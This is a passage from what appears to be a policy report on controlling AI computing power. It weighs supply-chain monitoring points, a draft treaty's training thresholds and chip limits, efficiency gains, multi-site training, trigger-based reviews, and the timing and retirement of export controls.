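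Another objection is that a government that controls computing power could abuse it to act against critics or smaller companies, and that large firms could lobby for rules that exclude competitors. The ability to switch off chips remotely would also give a few chip-producing countries power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware and ordinary chips, limiting by law what information officials can demand, and letting courts review officials' decisions. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would also make it harder for one of them to abuse the power, though Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail.

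Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. The treaty would also still carry its own risk. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10²² operations, so either country could block a medium-sized project in any member country.

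Progress in training methods may be a more fundamental difficulty. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall at that rate too:

years until the limit is one chip = ln 16 ÷ ln 3 = 2.5.

Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten this to about eight months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and chip designs, though it acknowledges that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

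Sastry and colleagues give a less drastic reply. They argue that efficiency gains also help the developers with the most chips, so the most capable models at any time will probably still need very large clusters. Controls would then affect who reaches a new capability first, and the delay before others reach it would give society time to prepare. This helps with risks that appear first at the frontier, but not with capabilities that remain dangerous after they become cheap to reproduce, or with specialised models that never needed much computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

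Training across several sites weakens controls that depend on finding one huge data centre. Experiments have shown that it works for models well below the frontier. Ansari describes the strongest version of this objection, from the scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that controlling AI computing would mean controlling distributed computing as a whole. But spreading a run over more sites does not reduce the number of accelerators it needs, and each accelerator still contains logic and memory from a few makers. Multi-site training should therefore weaken production monitoring less than it weakens site inspections. This is an inference from the AND/OR diagram, in which multi-site training adds alternatives only to the site layer.

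The draft's limit on memory also helps. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At 14 bytes per parameter, that is enough for the parameters and training state of a model with about 91 billion parameters, with no room left for the calculation itself. The invented developer's 500-billion-parameter model would not fit. The limit will become less useful if better methods make smaller models more capable or let sites share a model efficiently.

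### Choosing points that stay critical

In the invented supply chain, {logic} and {packager} remained critical in both years, while growth elsewhere changed the roles of H1 and the sites. A rule that takes years to negotiate should preferably use a point that remains critical under several plausible forecasts. The table applies this test to the real supply chain. Its judgements are inferences from the combined evidence in earlier sections.

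| Point | Strength as a place to monitor | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | One supplier, but the number of machines doesn't show what factories make with them | A working Chinese machine |
| Leading-edge logic | Nearly all passes through TSMC, mixed with many other products | Competitive plants at Samsung, Intel or SMIC |
| HBM | Three main makers, and almost all of it goes into accelerators | New makers such as CXMT, or designs that need less of it |
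| Advanced packaging | One dominant firm, and most of its output is accelerators | Growth at partner firms |
| Cloud services | Records already exist | Developers that own their data centres |

Packaging may be changing fastest. If the 2026 estimate that includes TSMC's partner firms is right, inspectors who visited only TSMC would miss between a quarter and a third of packaging capacity. Counting the same accelerators at two points, such as memory and packaging, would expose some of these gaps because the totals would not match.

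### When to review a rule

Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls and thresholds at least once a year, because they can become too loose or too strict. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can alter a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Policymakers have to be clear about a threshold's purpose before changing it, because the purpose determines whether it should rise or fall. Frontier training runs have been doubling in size about every six months, according to Ansari, so a threshold meant to cover only the largest models would have to rise fourfold a year. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, but at that rate the increase would be out of date after about 20 months. A threshold meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability would instead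 have to fall about threefold a year.

A fixed calendar can also miss sudden changes, so it makes sense to add triggers based on measurements. None of the sources specifies a set of triggers, so those below are suggestions, and the numbers are examples.

| Measurement | Possible trigger | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accelerator production at monitored plants | Below 95% | Which plants to inspect |
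| Largest supplier's share of an input | Down by 10 percentage points | Whether restriction still works |
| Use of available capacity | Below 80% for two quarters | Rules meant to ration a scarce input |
| Computing power needed for a fixed test result | Down by two-thirds | Training thresholds |
| Target country's own output | Above half of its former imports | Whether denial still reduces its supply |

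The change that triggers a rule has to be larger than the measurement error. Estimates of the share of packaging capacity that the main designers used in 2025 ranged from 81% to 93%, so a rule with a trigger at 90% could switch on or off without any real change in that share. Requiring the same result for two quarters, from two independent sources, would reduce false alarms. Officials could also require suppliers to report capacity confidentially, which would give better data than estimates based on company accounts.

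### How long a control takes to work

For a restriction on a component,

delay = time to agree the rule + notice period + production already under way + buyers' stocks.

A ban on memory might take 12 months to negotiate and give one month's notice. If two months' worth of chips are already in production and the buyer has 21 months of memory in stock, as in the earlier calculation for China, chip output would fall only three years after negotiations begin. By then the shortage may have moved to a different input, as it did between 2024 and 2026.

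Controls built into the chips take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the concentration that lets governments impose such designs has eroded by about 2032.

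The second part of that delay depends on how fast the stock grows. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made in the next four years will supply at least 97% of it by the end of that period. With growth of 30% a year, they would supply only about 65%, ignoring retirements. A slowdown in investment would therefore lengthen the delay for any rule that applies only to new chips.

### Retiring a control

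A restriction that no longer reduces anyone's computing power still costs exporters sales and encourages the target to find other suppliers. Lawmakers can address this by giving each restriction an expiry date and requiring evidence to renew it. That evidence should show what the target would gain if the restriction ended. The end of a shortage is not enough reason to let a restriction lapse, because it shows only that the input is no longer a bottleneck.

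Barnett's concern about irreversible changes is a reason for caution in lifting controls. A government can restore a reporting rule within months. It can stop further sales of chips, but it has no easy way to recover those already sold, and a country that has received chipmaking machines may be able to use them for decades. Governments therefore have to weigh the harm of keeping a control too long against the harm of being unable to restore it. That favours short expiry periods for reporting rules and rationing, and a much higher standard of evidence before lifting controls on chipmaking equipment.
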